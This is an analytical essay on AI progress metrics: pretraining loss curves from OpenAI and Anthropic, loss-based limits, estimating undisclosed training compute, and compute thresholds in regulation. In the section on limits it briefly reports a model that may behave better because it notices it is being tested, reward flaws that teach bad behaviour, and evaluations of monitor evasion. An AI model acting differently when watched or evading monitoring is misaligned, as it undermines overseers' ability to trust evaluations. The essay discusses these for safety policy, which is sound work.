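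This change happened in 2024, so it can't explain the fall in 2026. A tokenizer alone could lower the loss from 0.902 to 0.761 only if its tokens held 16% less text. That would be an unusual choice, since shorter tokens make a model slower and more expensive to run.

**The size of the test set.** According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI admits that it used only a small amount of held-out text. Random error is probably not a serious problem for the large changes in loss. If the loss on individual tokens has a standard deviation of 2 and the test set is equivalent to 10,000 independent tokens, the standard error is 0.02, compared with a fall of 0.14 between o3 and GPT-6.2 Astra. The error in that difference would be smaller still, because a passage that is hard for one model is usually hard for the other. But differences as small as the 0.002 between o1 and o3 mean very little.

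**Code from one company.** Ord also objects that recent models train with more emphasis on code, so a test on code would exaggerate their general improvement. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* provides some evidence against this. Ivanov measured the base-model loss of 19 open-weight reasoning models, with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters, on web text, code and miscellaneous text. The losses on the three mixtures correlated strongly, and the relationship between loss and capability was similar for each.

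This makes code less likely to be a misleading test in general. However, each of Ivanov's mixtures combines three datasets, and the correlations between single datasets were sometimes weaker. OpenAI's test is a single dataset from one company, and its models may have moved towards code more sharply than the open-weight models did. A second OpenAI curve on ordinary prose would best address these concerns.

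Contamination can lower a model's loss, because a model can score well on text it has already seen. To lower the loss from 0.902 to 0.761 through memorisation alone, the model would have to have memorised about 16% of the test code, assuming it predicted that code perfectly. A leak of that size is unlikely for a test set the company deliberately held out, though near-copies of the same functions could have entered the training data.

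The age of the code could have a similar effect without any leak. If programmers wrote the test code in 2025, it uses libraries and conventions that GPT-4 could not have encountered. Loss would then drop when OpenAI's training data first included public code from that period, which could look like a sudden improvement in pretraining. OpenAI could check this by reporting losses separately for older and newer files. Ivanov limited this problem by using only text written after every model's training data ended.

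None of these distortions alone seems large enough to cause the whole decline in 2026, but together they could easily change METR's ratio, especially because it depends on a slope of only 0.022 in the earlier years.

### Comparing the two companies' curves

The losses reported for GPT-6.2 Astra (0.761) and Anthropic's Fable 5.2 (0.237) don't show which model is better at predicting text, because the companies used different test data and tokenizers. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) notes that Anthropic's tokenizer splits text into many more tokens per word. Suppose two models assign the same probability to a passage, with a total loss of 240. If one model's tokenizer splits the passage into 300 tokens and the other's splits it into 400, their losses per token are 0.80 and 0.60.

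OpenAI employees replied that adjusting for this is easy, and they are right about the tokenizer. Dividing the total loss by the number of bytes gives 0.20 per byte for both models. The adjustment doesn't correct for differences in the test text, because some text is harder to predict.

Percentage changes in loss are not comparable either. Suppose the irreducible loss is 0.2 on one company's test text and 0.6 on the other's, and both companies reduce the rest of their loss from 0.3 to 0.2. The first company's total loss falls by 20%, from 0.5 to 0.4, and the second's falls by only 11%, from 0.9 to 0.8, although both made the same progress.

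Readers can still compare the shapes of the curves, meaning when each was flat and when it bent, provided that each company measured all its models in the same way. On that assumption, OpenAI's base models improved little between 2023 and 2025, while Anthropic's continued to improve. METR suggests this may explain part of the difference in their acceleration.

A direct comparison would require measuring each model's loss per byte on a shared text that neither company had trained on. Outsiders can do this for open-weight base models, as Ivanov did. For closed models, someone inside each company has to run the test.

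### Why loss against date is not a scaling law

A scaling law describes how loss changes with compute while the methods stay the same. On a chart of loss against date, both can change between one point and the next. Suppose that the loss of a well-designed model follows

L = E + k / (M × C)^γ

where E is the irreducible loss, C is training compute, and k and γ are constants. M is algorithmic efficiency, the factor by which better methods or data reduce the compute needed for a given result. C and M appear only as a product, which forecasters call effective compute. A run with ten times the compute and a method ten times as efficient therefore produce the same loss.

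Even the growth in the product is hard to calculate, because nobody outside OpenAI knows E for its code. The table shows how much effective compute would have had to grow between o3 and GPT-6.2 Astra under three guesses for E. It uses an exponent of 0.154, which the original Chinchilla formula gives for compute-optimal models. That exponent may be wrong for code.

| Assumed irreducible loss | Growth in effective compute needed to go from 0.902 to 0.761 |
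|---|---|
| 0.3 | 6 times |
| 0.5 | 16 times |
| 0.6 | 59 times |

If a loss curve implies a 16-fold increase in effective compute, OpenAI could have used 16 times the compute with unchanged methods, the same compute with methods 16 times as efficient, or four times the compute with methods four times as efficient. The difference matters because growth in compute depends on chips, electricity and money, while better methods can spread to other developers and make the same performance cheaper. Anthropic's only public statement about its training compute is that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP.

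The formula also affects how to interpret a change in slope. If effective compute grows by the same factor every year, the loss above E shrinks by the same percentage every year, so the curve gradually flattens. A line that becomes seven times steeper therefore requires more than a sevenfold change in the growth rate of effective compute. With E at 0.5, METR's slopes imply that effective compute grew by a factor of about 1.4 a year before February 2026 and about 24 a year afterwards, and the slow growth needs explaining as much as the fast growth.

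gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, offers an account that covers both. On this view, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Greg Brockman, the company's president, described a model from around March 2026 as the product of two years of research coming together. OpenAI then had two years of ordinary improvements to apply and more computing power than its earlier runs had used. About five or six months separate that model from GPT-6.2 Astra, long enough for another large run.

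gw treats this as the default explanation and criticises METR for leaving it out. It deserves that status, because it needs no new cause and the timing fits. But it relies partly on public remarks and outside guesses about run lengths, and the loss curve alone can't confirm it. If it is right, the steep slope is mostly a one-time recovery and should ease once the backlog is used up. If AI systems are speeding up pretraining research, the slope could stay steep or become steeper. Pachocki thinks that a new wave of fundamental advances in pretraining could conceivably arrive as soon as 2027.

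Publishing more points of the same kind would eventually help distinguish these explanations, but it wouldn't separate the effect of compute from that of methods, because the two tend to advance together. Pachocki (2026) observes in the September essay *An Alien Mind* that meaningful progress in algorithms usually goes with access to more compute. A company that gets more chips can train larger models and also run more experiments to improve its methods, so both effects appear at about the same time.

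Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomes OpenAI's release but asks for the same plot with training FLOP on the horizontal axis. That would be the most useful addition. If two models used similar compute and the later one had a lower loss, better methods or data would have to explain the difference, provided that the measurement was sound. A few other details would also help:

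| Additional information | What it would help to establish |
|---|---|
| Training compute of each model | Whether loss fell at a fixed amount of compute |
| Parameters and tokens | Whether OpenAI trained some models past the compute optimum to make them cheaper to run |
| Date when each pretraining run ended | Whether the break reflects research or the timing of releases |
| Which releases share a base model | How many independent points the trend contains |
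| Loss per byte on code and on prose | Whether the tokenizer or a focus on code changed the trend |

### Proposals for limits based on loss

Pachocki published the data partly to support a proposal that developers agree on common limits based on loss and other measurements. Developers would commit not to cross a limit until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour, such as a successor to the current practice of monitoring a model's written reasoning. OpenAI employees stressed that the post was not yet a specific rule.

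Loss summarises broad ability in one number and saturates more slowly than most benchmarks. Developers can measure it before reinforcement learning begins, so it could give an early warning of abilities that nobody has tested for.

Kaplan accepts that loss is an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. One is that loss doesn't reflect the gains from reinforcement learning. GPT-4o and o3 have nearly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, as Lorica (2026) also notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*.

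Kaplan's second concern is that companies could easily make their reported loss worse. They could change how the learning rate falls at the end of training, add a second training objective, or let the format of the test data differ from that of the training data. None of these changes has to weaken the finished product, and customers don't pay for a low pretraining loss. Making a model look worse on a capability index is harder, because the company has to either weaken the product or misreport its results.

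Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It gives some correct tokens a probability of zero, so its loss is infinite, but it could still be very capable. A milder version would be hard to notice. If a developer multiplied all of a model's probabilities by 0.95 and spread the remaining 5% thinly over the whole vocabulary, the loss would rise by about 0.05. That is more than the gap in loss between GPT-6.2 Astra and OpenAI's internal model, yet the model would rank next tokens in the same order.

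Davidmanheim replies that most other plausible measures are even easier to manipulate, but agrees that deliberate sabotage on a known dataset would be trivial. Existing loss curves come from companies that have no minimum loss to stay above and are mainly tempted to look advanced. If such a limit existed, a company approaching it would gain from reporting a higher loss, so the same chart would be weaker evidence.

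The third drawback is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more intensive reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers riskier. Anthropic runs thousands of training environments for this, and a flaw in the reward for even one of them can teach a model bad behaviour. Kaplan also compares four recent Claude models on an automated test for misaligned behaviour, where lower scores are better. The scores improve with the strength of the base model, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. This is weak evidence, as Kaplan acknowledges, because Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested and may have behaved better for that reason.

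OpenAI has the opposite concern. As loss falls, models can do more without written reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor. Kaplan concedes this but expects the models used as monitors to improve as well. Neither company has published data that shows which risk is larger.

Other critics object to limits on capability in general. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman argues that companies would continue to improve their algorithms while they waited at a limit, so progress could jump once the limit ended or someone stole the research. Stein-Perlman would prefer caps on compute, or a delay before companies use new models.

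Anthropic's alternative keeps loss as an early warning and adds capability indexes, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI speeds up AI research. It also includes a waiting period before a company uses a new frontier model to develop more capable ones. Both companies have committed to embedded evaluators, outsiders who would have access similar to an employee's and could test unreleased models. If that access includes base models, the evaluators could measure loss per byte on the same private text at both companies without either having to publish its training compute.

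## Estimating training compute that a developer has not disclosed

OpenAI and Anthropic published their loss curves without training compute, so readers have to estimate the compute to relate loss to it. If a developer states a model's parameter count N and training token count D, 6ND gives a good estimate. For the leading closed models, outsiders have to estimate compute from leaked chip counts, prices or test scores, and these estimates can be wrong by a factor of 30.

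### Methods, from most to least reliable

Epoch AI maintains a large public database of training compute. Its guide to the methods, Epoch AI's *Estimation*, starts with any total that the developer reports. Without one, Epoch prefers to count operations, which for a language model means 6ND. If N or D is missing, it uses the hardware:

C = chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation

Peak speed is the chip's rated number of operations per second, which depends on the number format. Utilisation is the share of that speed that the run achieves. Large runs typically reach 30% to 50%, because chips spend time waiting for memory and for one another.

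For example, OpenAI said that its 2020 image model ImageGPT took roughly 2,500 V100-days, meaning the work of 2,500 V100 chips for one day. Epoch assumed 16-bit numbers, for which the V100 has a peak of 1.25 × 10^14 operations per second, and a utilisation of 30%:

2,500 × 86,400 × (1.25 × 10^14) × 0.3 ≈ 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP

Epoch gives each estimate one of three ratings, each corresponding to a 90% interval. The rating depends on how much Epoch had to assume, so the hardware method appears in the table three times.

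| Basis of the estimate | Epoch's rating | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Total reported by the developer, or 6ND from stated parameters and tokens | Confident | Within a factor of 3 |
| Hardware and time reported, utilisation assumed | Confident | Within a factor of 3 |
| Hardware and time reported, number format also unclear | Likely | Within a factor of 10 |
| Chip numbers and training time assumed or second-hand | Typically Speculative | Within a factor of 31 |
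| Benchmark scores | No fixed rating | – |

Even when an estimate of 10^26 FLOP has the best rating, Confident, the actual compute could be anywhere from 3.3 × 10^25 to 3 × 10^26 FLOP. The rating is for whichever of a model's compute, parameters and dataset size is least certain, so a poor rating doesn't always mean that the compute estimate is poor.

### Calibrating the hardware method on Llama 3

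Meta disclosed enough about its 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to test the hardware method against 6ND, which gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Meta reports 30.84 million hours of H100 time for training in the model card, and utilisation of 38% to 43%, depending on the configuration, in the technical report. The H100's peak speed in the 16-bit format Meta used is 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second, so the chips could have performed 1.1 × 10^26 operations at full speed.

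| Assumed utilisation | Estimated compute (FLOP) | Difference from 3.8 × 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| 30%, the bottom of Epoch's typical range | 3.3 × 10^25 | −13% |
| 38%, Meta's lowest figure | 4.2 × 10^25 | +10% |
| 43%, Meta's highest figure | 4.7 × 10^25 | +24% |
| 50%, the top of Epoch's typical range | 5.5 × 10^25 | +44% |

Meta's own utilisation figures give an estimate that is 10% to 24% too high. The most likely reason is that Meta measured utilisation while the run was going well, whereas the GPU-hours probably include crashes and restarts. Meta reported that more than 90% of the elapsed time went to useful training. If the share was 90%, a utilisation of 41% would give 4.1 × 10^25, which is 7% too high. The attention operations that 6ND leaves out account for roughly another 4%. The GPU-hours may also include some post-training.

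The hardware method works well when a developer reports chip-hours. A reader who did not know Meta's utilisation and assumed a typical 40% would have had a compute estimate that was wrong by about 16%, far less than the factor of 3 that Epoch allows.

### How the errors multiply for an undisclosed model

OpenAI has never published the training compute of GPT-4. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, leaked data analysed by the research firm SemiAnalysis suggest that the company used around 25,000 A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. Each A100 has a peak 16-bit speed of 3.12 × 10^14 operations per second. At 30% to 50% utilisation, the training run would have used between 1.8 × 10^25 and 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP.

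That range spans less than a factor of 2, yet Epoch rates its GPT-4 estimate Speculative. The calculation depends on the leak being accurate. If the leak describes a different run or omits part of the training, the range is too narrow, and a better estimate of utilisation would not correct it.

Outsiders often have no leak to start from when estimating compute for newer closed models. They can instead start with all of the developer's chips, as Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) does. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2025, which Epoch converts to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents (enough chips to match the peak speed of that many H100s). This estimate can be checked against media reports that OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud computing that year. At $2 per H100-hour, that would rent about 900,000 chips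 all year, which is plausible if the total grew from about 400,000 to 1.7 million.

The difficult step is estimating how much of the fleet's compute went to training one model, because the same chips also serve customers and run experiments. The table gives illustrative ranges for a hypothetical flagship model trained by a company of OpenAI's size.

| Input | Low | High | High divided by low |
|---|---|---|---|
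| Chips (3% to 15% of the fleet) | 51,000 | 255,000 | 5 |
| Training time | 60 days | 120 days | 2 |
| Peak speed (16-bit or 8-bit numbers) | 0.99 × 10^15 | 1.98 × 10^15 | 2 |
| Utilisation | 30% | 50% | 1.7 |
| **Training compute (FLOP)** | 7.8 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^27 | 33 |

None of the four ranges looks unreasonable, but their product spans a factor of 33. It is unlikely that every input is at the same extreme, however. If each range is a 90% interval and the errors are independent, the squares of their logarithms add up:

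(ln R)² = (ln 5)² + (ln 2)² + (ln 2)² + (ln 1.67)²

This gives R ≈ 7, or an interval from about 1.7 × 10^26 to 1.2 × 10^27. Learning the exact utilisation would reduce R only to 6.6, but learning the number of chips, which a journalist might find out, would reduce it to 3.

Extrapolating from a company's earlier models is even riskier. Transformer notes that before GPT-5, each numbered GPT model used roughly 100 times the compute of the previous one, a trend that would have put GPT-5 at about 10^27 FLOP. But Epoch estimates that GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. The same article reports estimates of both 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP for one xAI run.

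### Working backwards from scores, prices and spending

When a model's training hardware is unknown, Epoch can infer compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute using models whose compute is known, then finds the compute at which the curve reaches the model's score. It repeats this with some benchmarks left out to check whether the estimate is stable, and combines the estimate with anything it knows about the developer's chips.

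Small differences in benchmark score produce large differences in estimated compute. Suppose ten times the compute raises a score from 70% to 80%. A model that scores three points higher for an unrelated reason, such as better post-training, will then appear to have used twice the compute.

The method also assumes that the developer's techniques are about as efficient as those of the models used to fit the curve. For leading models from 2024, Epoch used only comparison models at least roughly as efficient as the Llama 3 family. If a developer has since become three times as efficient, the estimate will be three times too high. Because the estimate assumes a level of efficiency, nobody can use it to measure efficiency. Epoch tells users of its database to exclude such estimates when they study how benchmark scores relate to compute.

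Analysts can also estimate a model's active parameters from its price per token. A guess at the company's profit margin gives its computing cost per token. With a further guess about utilisation, that cost gives the operations per token, and dividing by two gives the active parameters. Serving speed puts a rough upper limit on the number of active parameters, because a chip has to read them from memory to produce each token, although techniques that produce several tokens per pass weaken this limit.

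Getting from size to training compute requires yet another assumption, the number of tokens per parameter (r). Since D = rN, the formula becomes C = 6rN², and any error in size counts twice. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on LessWrong, had used this approach for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 models, and explains in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) how he revised the result after Anthropic's statement of 4 December:

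| | Active parameters | Tokens per parameter | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier guess | 650 billion | 120 | 3.0 × 10^26 |
| Revised guess | 450 billion | 60 | 7.3 × 10^25 |

Nesov's revision lowered the size estimate by less than a third but the compute estimate by more than three quarters. The main changes were a lower utilisation when the model serves customers (about 0.4 instead of 0.6 to 0.7), 16-bit instead of 8-bit training, and fewer tokens per parameter. Each version is a reasonable estimate from the same prices. The revised one doesn't confirm Anthropic's statement, because Nesov chose its inputs to fit that statement.

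Training compute is easier to estimate when the developer states a training cost. In a 2025 message that Willison quotes, Anthropic told the writer Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train and was not a 10^26 FLOP model. These claims are consistent, since $30 million buys about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP at $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilisation. Anthropic didn't say whether the cost covered failed runs or staff.

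### How much is missing

Epoch's database covers more than 3,700 models, according to Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable AI models*. The site's chart includes only the notable ones, and most of its points are indirect estimates. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, points out that half of the models are missing from the chart because Epoch could not estimate their training compute. Developers had not reported training compute for any of the models on a timeline of the leading ones, and almost none of those from the past year had an estimate.

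Ritchie also warns that the indirect estimates can be off by a factor of 30. That is the limit of Epoch's lowest rating, so it applies to models like GPT-4 but not to most open-weight models, whose developers publish parameter and token counts. Gaps in the data have also grown at the frontier, where Epoch says it has had limited data on closed models since early 2025.

In December 2026, Our World in Data called on AI companies to publish the training compute of every model. In *AI leaders say they want transparency*, Bachler (2026), writing with Hannah Ritchie and Esteban Ortiz-Ospina, argues that the figures would help people judge the pace of progress. If progress comes mostly from more compute, the years needed to build chip factories, power plants and grid connections will limit it. Export controls and local opposition to data centres could slow it further. Better methods face few such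 limits, so progress that comes mainly from them could leave governments little time to react.

Companies could adopt this proposal faster than most transparency measures because they already have the numbers and could publish them the same day. A system for reporting security incidents or describing safety tests would take time to set up.

In a comment on Ritchie's post, Kevin Lacker objects that companies' figures would be inconsistent because they count FLOP in different ways, and that an operation on an old chip is not worth the same as one on a new chip. His first point is correct. A company that counts a multiplication followed by an addition as one operation will report half the figure of a company that, like Epoch, counts them as two. Companies may also differ in whether they include post-training, abandoned runs or the generation of synthetic data.

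These differences would rarely add up to a factor of 30, though, and a company could remove most of the ambiguity by explaining in a few sentences what it counted. A clearly defined figure that is off by a factor of 2 would still be much better than no figure.

Lacker's point about chips matters less for scaling laws than for costs. A newer chip does the same operations faster and more cheaply, but the loss formula depends on the number of operations. The number format is a more serious complication, because Epoch counts an operation on 8-bit numbers the same as one on 16-bit numbers. A report should therefore state the format alongside the total number of operations.

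### Anthropic's statement of December 2026

IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said on 4 December, the day the company released its loss curve, that outsiders generally overestimate how much compute it uses. According to McCandlish, most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier, and some took considerably less. McCandlish acknowledged that the disclosure hurts Anthropic competitively but thought the matter too important to keep secret.

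The limit is only a few times the compute of Llama 3, which is surprisingly low given how much Anthropic's loss has fallen since 2024. If those models are among the "most", Nesov's earlier guess of 3 × 10^26 FLOP for Opus 4 was more than three times too high. That is quite accurate for an outside estimate, but the error was still large enough to put the models on the wrong side of a legal threshold.

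McCandlish attributes many recent gains to better algorithms rather than just more compute, and expects progress to accelerate as AI systems take over more of the research, even if training runs don't grow much. The statement is consistent with this view but doesn't prove it, because McCandlish gave no training compute totals for individual models.

McCandlish also did not say which models are below the limit. Nesov points out that Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's largest models, could have used more than 10^26 FLOP without making the statement false, and thinks Opus 5.5 probably used more than that. A forecaster therefore can't assume that the limit applies to Fable 5.2.

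The method of counting is also unclear. According to the LessWrong user backslashN, McCandlish later clarified on social media that the figure includes post-training. That would make the claim stronger, since the total for pretraining alone would be even lower. But it leaves two other questions open:

- **Shared pretraining.** Nesov suspects that Fable 5.2 is a further-trained version of Fable 5 instead of a new model. If Anthropic counted only the additional training for such releases, their totals would be far too low. Epoch's convention is to include the base model's compute.
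- **Help from larger models.** A small model can learn from the outputs of a bigger one, a technique called distillation. Nesov thinks one Opus release may have learned from Mythos in this way. The small model's own total might then be below 10^26 FLOP even though nobody could have made it without the larger run.

A table with one row per model, giving pretraining compute, post-training compute, the number format and the starting checkpoint, would answer all of this.

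### Consequences for rules with compute thresholds

California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Legislators narrowed an earlier version of the bill, partly by excluding models below that threshold, according to a California State Assembly analysis. McCandlish's statement implies that most of Anthropic's 2026 models, including some at the frontier, may fall below the threshold. The company would still be covered if at least one of its models exceeded it.

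The gap has already mattered in practice. Pho (2026) reported in September that SB 53 had not applied to a hack involving OpenAI (*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). McCandlish likewise cites an incident that escaped regulation because of the compute threshold, involving the model-sharing platform Hugging Face.

Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended lowering the threshold to 10^25 FLOP for large developers. McCandlish says this could affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently and so has more models between the current and proposed thresholds. Anthropic can't verify this because it doesn't know its competitors' figures either.

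A lower threshold would give regulators more models to supervise. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) extrapolated past growth in compute to the end of 2028:

| Threshold | Median forecast of released models above it | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 81 | 45 to 148 |

Lowering the threshold tenfold would roughly double the number of models above it. But the forecast relies on estimates of past compute. If outsiders have overestimated the compute used in other companies' training runs, as they did with Anthropic's, fewer models will exceed 10^26 FLOP than forecast, and a larger share of capable models will fall between the two thresholds.

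The same paper considers thresholds defined relative to the largest training run at the time, which would rise automatically as runs grow. To apply such a rule, regulators would need to know how much compute the largest run had used, a figure companies keep secret.

Other rules depend less on a single estimate. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that European Union regulators can also designate a model below the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold if it poses a systemic risk. In California, the limits in SB 27, a bill introduced on 8 December 2026, would apply to developers that have both trained at least one model with more than 10^25 FLOP and spent over $1 billion on frontier research and development in the past year, according to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). The spending test would exempt a small company that trains one fairly large model. A large developer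 could not avoid the rules just by becoming more efficient, unless it got below 10^25 FLOP.

Independent checks could also reduce the need for outside estimates, because verifiers with access to a company's training logs could add up the compute directly. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, November 2026) announced recommendations that would require independent testing and verification throughout training and deployment.

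Undisclosed training compute is a harder problem for international agreements. Some proposals would let researchers publish better training methods because inspectors would monitor every computing cluster large enough to use them dangerously. backslashN argues that such monitoring becomes much harder if frontier models need less than 10^26 FLOP. At 40% utilisation, a 10^26 FLOP run takes about 29,000 H100s for 100 days and costs around $140 million at $2 per chip-hour. A 10^25 FLOP run takes about 2,900 H100s for the same period and costs around $14 million, so many more organisations could afford and hide it.

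Nesov replies that the danger depends on how much compute each model needs. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and newer methods are three times as efficient, matching it today would still take about 10^26 FLOP, and matching Fable 5.2 would take more. Both the original compute figure and the efficiency gain are guesses. An inspector deciding how small a cluster to monitor would need the actual figures for the most capable models, and McCandlish's statement may not cover those models.

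## Separating growth in compute from better training methods

Outsiders can at best infer only a model's effective compute, the product of its training compute and its algorithmic efficiency, from its loss or test scores. They divide this by their estimate of training compute and attribute the rest to better methods and data. If they underestimate the growth in compute, they overestimate the growth in efficiency by the same factor.

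*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this method to the way economists measure technological progress, as the growth in output that extra labour and capital don't explain. But economists have published statistics on labour and capital, whereas AI forecasters often have to guess how much compute was used.

### Two forecasts from one growth rate

Suppose that effective compute grew 12-fold in a year. Training compute may have grown fourfold and efficiency threefold, or training compute may have stayed flat while efficiency grew 12-fold. As long as past trends continue, effective compute will be 12³, or 1,728, times as large after three years in either case.

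Now suppose that a shortage of chips stops training compute from growing:

| Years under the limit | Effective compute if efficiency grows threefold a year | Effective compute if efficiency grows 12-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 times | 12 times |
| 2 | 9 times | 144 times |
| 3 | 27 times | 1,728 times |

After three years the forecasts differ by a factor of 64. In the threefold case, effective compute would take 6.8 years to reach 1,728 times its starting level under the strict limit. If a milder limit let compute grow by 50% a year, effective compute would reach 91 times its starting level after three years. In the 12-fold case even the strict limit has no effect, because compute wasn't growing anyway. That case is plausible, since Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes a recent year in which capabilities improved without much growth in training compute.

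The table assumes that efficiency keeps growing at the same rate without more chips. This is doubtful because researchers need chips for experiments. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) instead assumes that investment in compute drives algorithmic progress. In its model, growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete is proportional to growth in compute, so a complete freeze would stop progress in both cases. Under OpenAI's projection of its compute, AI that can do month-long tasks with 80% reliability is delayed by seven years in the model. The paper describes its experimental support for this model as limited.

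### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

Only the ratio of two compute estimates matters for growth, so an error that affects both equally has no effect. In this example, effective compute grew 12-fold between two models:

| Estimates used | First model (FLOP) | Second model (FLOP) | Growth in compute | Implied growth in efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2 × 10^25 | 8 × 10^25 | 4 times | 3 times |
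| Both three times too high | 6 × 10^25 | 2.4 × 10^26 | 4 times | 3 times |
| Only the second three times too high | 2 × 10^25 | 2.4 × 10^26 | 12 times | None |
| Only the first three times too high | 6 × 10^25 | 8 × 10^25 | 1.3 times | 9 times |

If an analyst assumes the same wrong chip utilisation every year, the error cancels out when they estimate growth in compute. Missing a developer's switch from 16-bit to 8-bit training does distort the growth estimate, because the error affects only the years after the switch. Anthropic's statement that outsiders overestimate its compute therefore changes estimates of its efficiency growth only if the overestimate has grown or shrunk over time.

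Distillation from a larger model can cause an especially large error of this kind. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities for 3% of the compute. An analyst who ignores the teacher's training run would see this as a more than thirtyfold gain in efficiency. As distillation becomes more common, efficiency appears to grow faster.

Errors also matter less over long periods. A threefold error in total growth changes the annual rate by a factor of 3 when growth is measured over one year, but only 1.2 over six. Over very short periods, the results can be absurd. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well, and used roughly a fifth of the compute. Compounded over a year, that fivefold monthly gain would be 5^12, or about 244 million times.

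### Estimating efficiency from published models

The most widely cited estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected more than 400 models tested on Wikipedia text or the Penn Treebank, an older collection of English text. For 231 of these, they had the publication date, loss, parameter count and training dataset size. The models date from 2012 to 2023.

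Their equation is the Chinchilla formula with effective parameters and effective data in place of the real ones:

N_eff = N × e^(α′(Y − Y₀))

D_eff = D × e^(β′(Y − Y₀))

Y is the year of publication, Y₀ is a reference year, and α′ and β′ are the rates at which better methods increase effective parameters and effective data. Because compute is proportional to N × D, effective compute grows at the sum of these two rates. If effective parameters doubled every 24 months and effective data every 12, effective compute would double every 8 months, since 1/24 + 1/12 = 1/8.

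After comparing about 90 versions of the equation, Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss had halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a gain of 2.7 times a year, with an interval of 1.8 to 6.3. Over nine years, the ends of the interval compound to total gains of about 190 times and 17 million times.

The most commonly quoted gain from better training methods, 22,000-fold between 2014 and 2023, is somewhere in the middle of the range of estimates. Ho and colleagues call it a naive extrapolation and did not directly observe even a 10,000-fold gain in their data. They estimate that physical compute grew about a million-fold over the same period, which would make compute responsible for nearly 60% of the combined growth on a logarithmic scale.

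The two causes are hard to separate with this method because developers tended to adopt new training methods and increase compute at the same time. The method also assumes that all developers had equally good training methods at any given date. The economist Parker Whitfill argued that this assumption could bias the result in either direction, and that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower. Epoch AI, where several of the study's researchers worked, calls this argument "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" in its essay. A later calculation with updated data gave a growth rate of 3 times a year, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 64.

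This analysis requires each model's parameter count and dataset size, which someone has to guess if the developer hasn't published them. If the most secretive developers also have the best methods, the analysis underestimates how much better methods contributed to the models that forecasters care about most. The analysis also can't separate the effect of better data from the effect of using the same data better.

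### Gains that grow with scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find the changes behind the 22,000-fold gain by training models with and without them. Most changes helped little, with individual improvements to activation functions, normalisation, optimisers and similar components each reducing the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Moving from an LSTM, the type of network common before the transformer, to a modern transformer reduced it by a factor of 7.9 at small scale. Multiplying the separately measured gains would have predicted a factor of 21.7, so combining the results of individual papers in this way exaggerates progress.

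The transformer's advantage grew with compute, however. It was 7.9-fold at a loss threshold of 3.4 and 29-fold at the harder threshold of 2.5. A difference in scaling exponents produces this pattern. Suppose that, as compute C increases, the loss above its irreducible level falls as C^−0.08 with an old method and C^−0.10 with a new one. To match the new method at compute C, the old one needs compute proportional to C^(0.10/0.08), or C^1.25, so the efficiency gain grows as C^0.25. From 10^17 to 10^22 FLOP, the gain would increase 18-fold with no change to either method.

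Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated their curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for the compute used to train a notable model in 2023. This gave a total gain in compute efficiency of 3,360 times since 2012, or about 2.1 times a year. The switch from LSTMs to early transformers contributed a factor of 352, and the change from Kaplan's to Chinchilla's way of dividing compute between model size and training data contributed a further factor of 3.7. Together they make up 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale.

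The measured rate of progress depends on the model used as the baseline. A series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers improves by about 63% a year when compared with an LSTM, but shows no growth when compared with an ordinary transformer, because its advantage stays constant at twofold.

In the chip-shortage example, the extreme case is that 88% of a threefold annual gain disappears once compute stops growing. Efficiency then grows only 1.14-fold a year, and after three years effective compute is 1.5 times its starting level instead of 27 times. The real loss would probably be smaller, because a better architecture usually helps somewhat even at a fixed budget. But standard estimates tend to ignore this loss. The main estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), for instance, assumes that better methods shift the line relating capability to compute without changing its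 slope.

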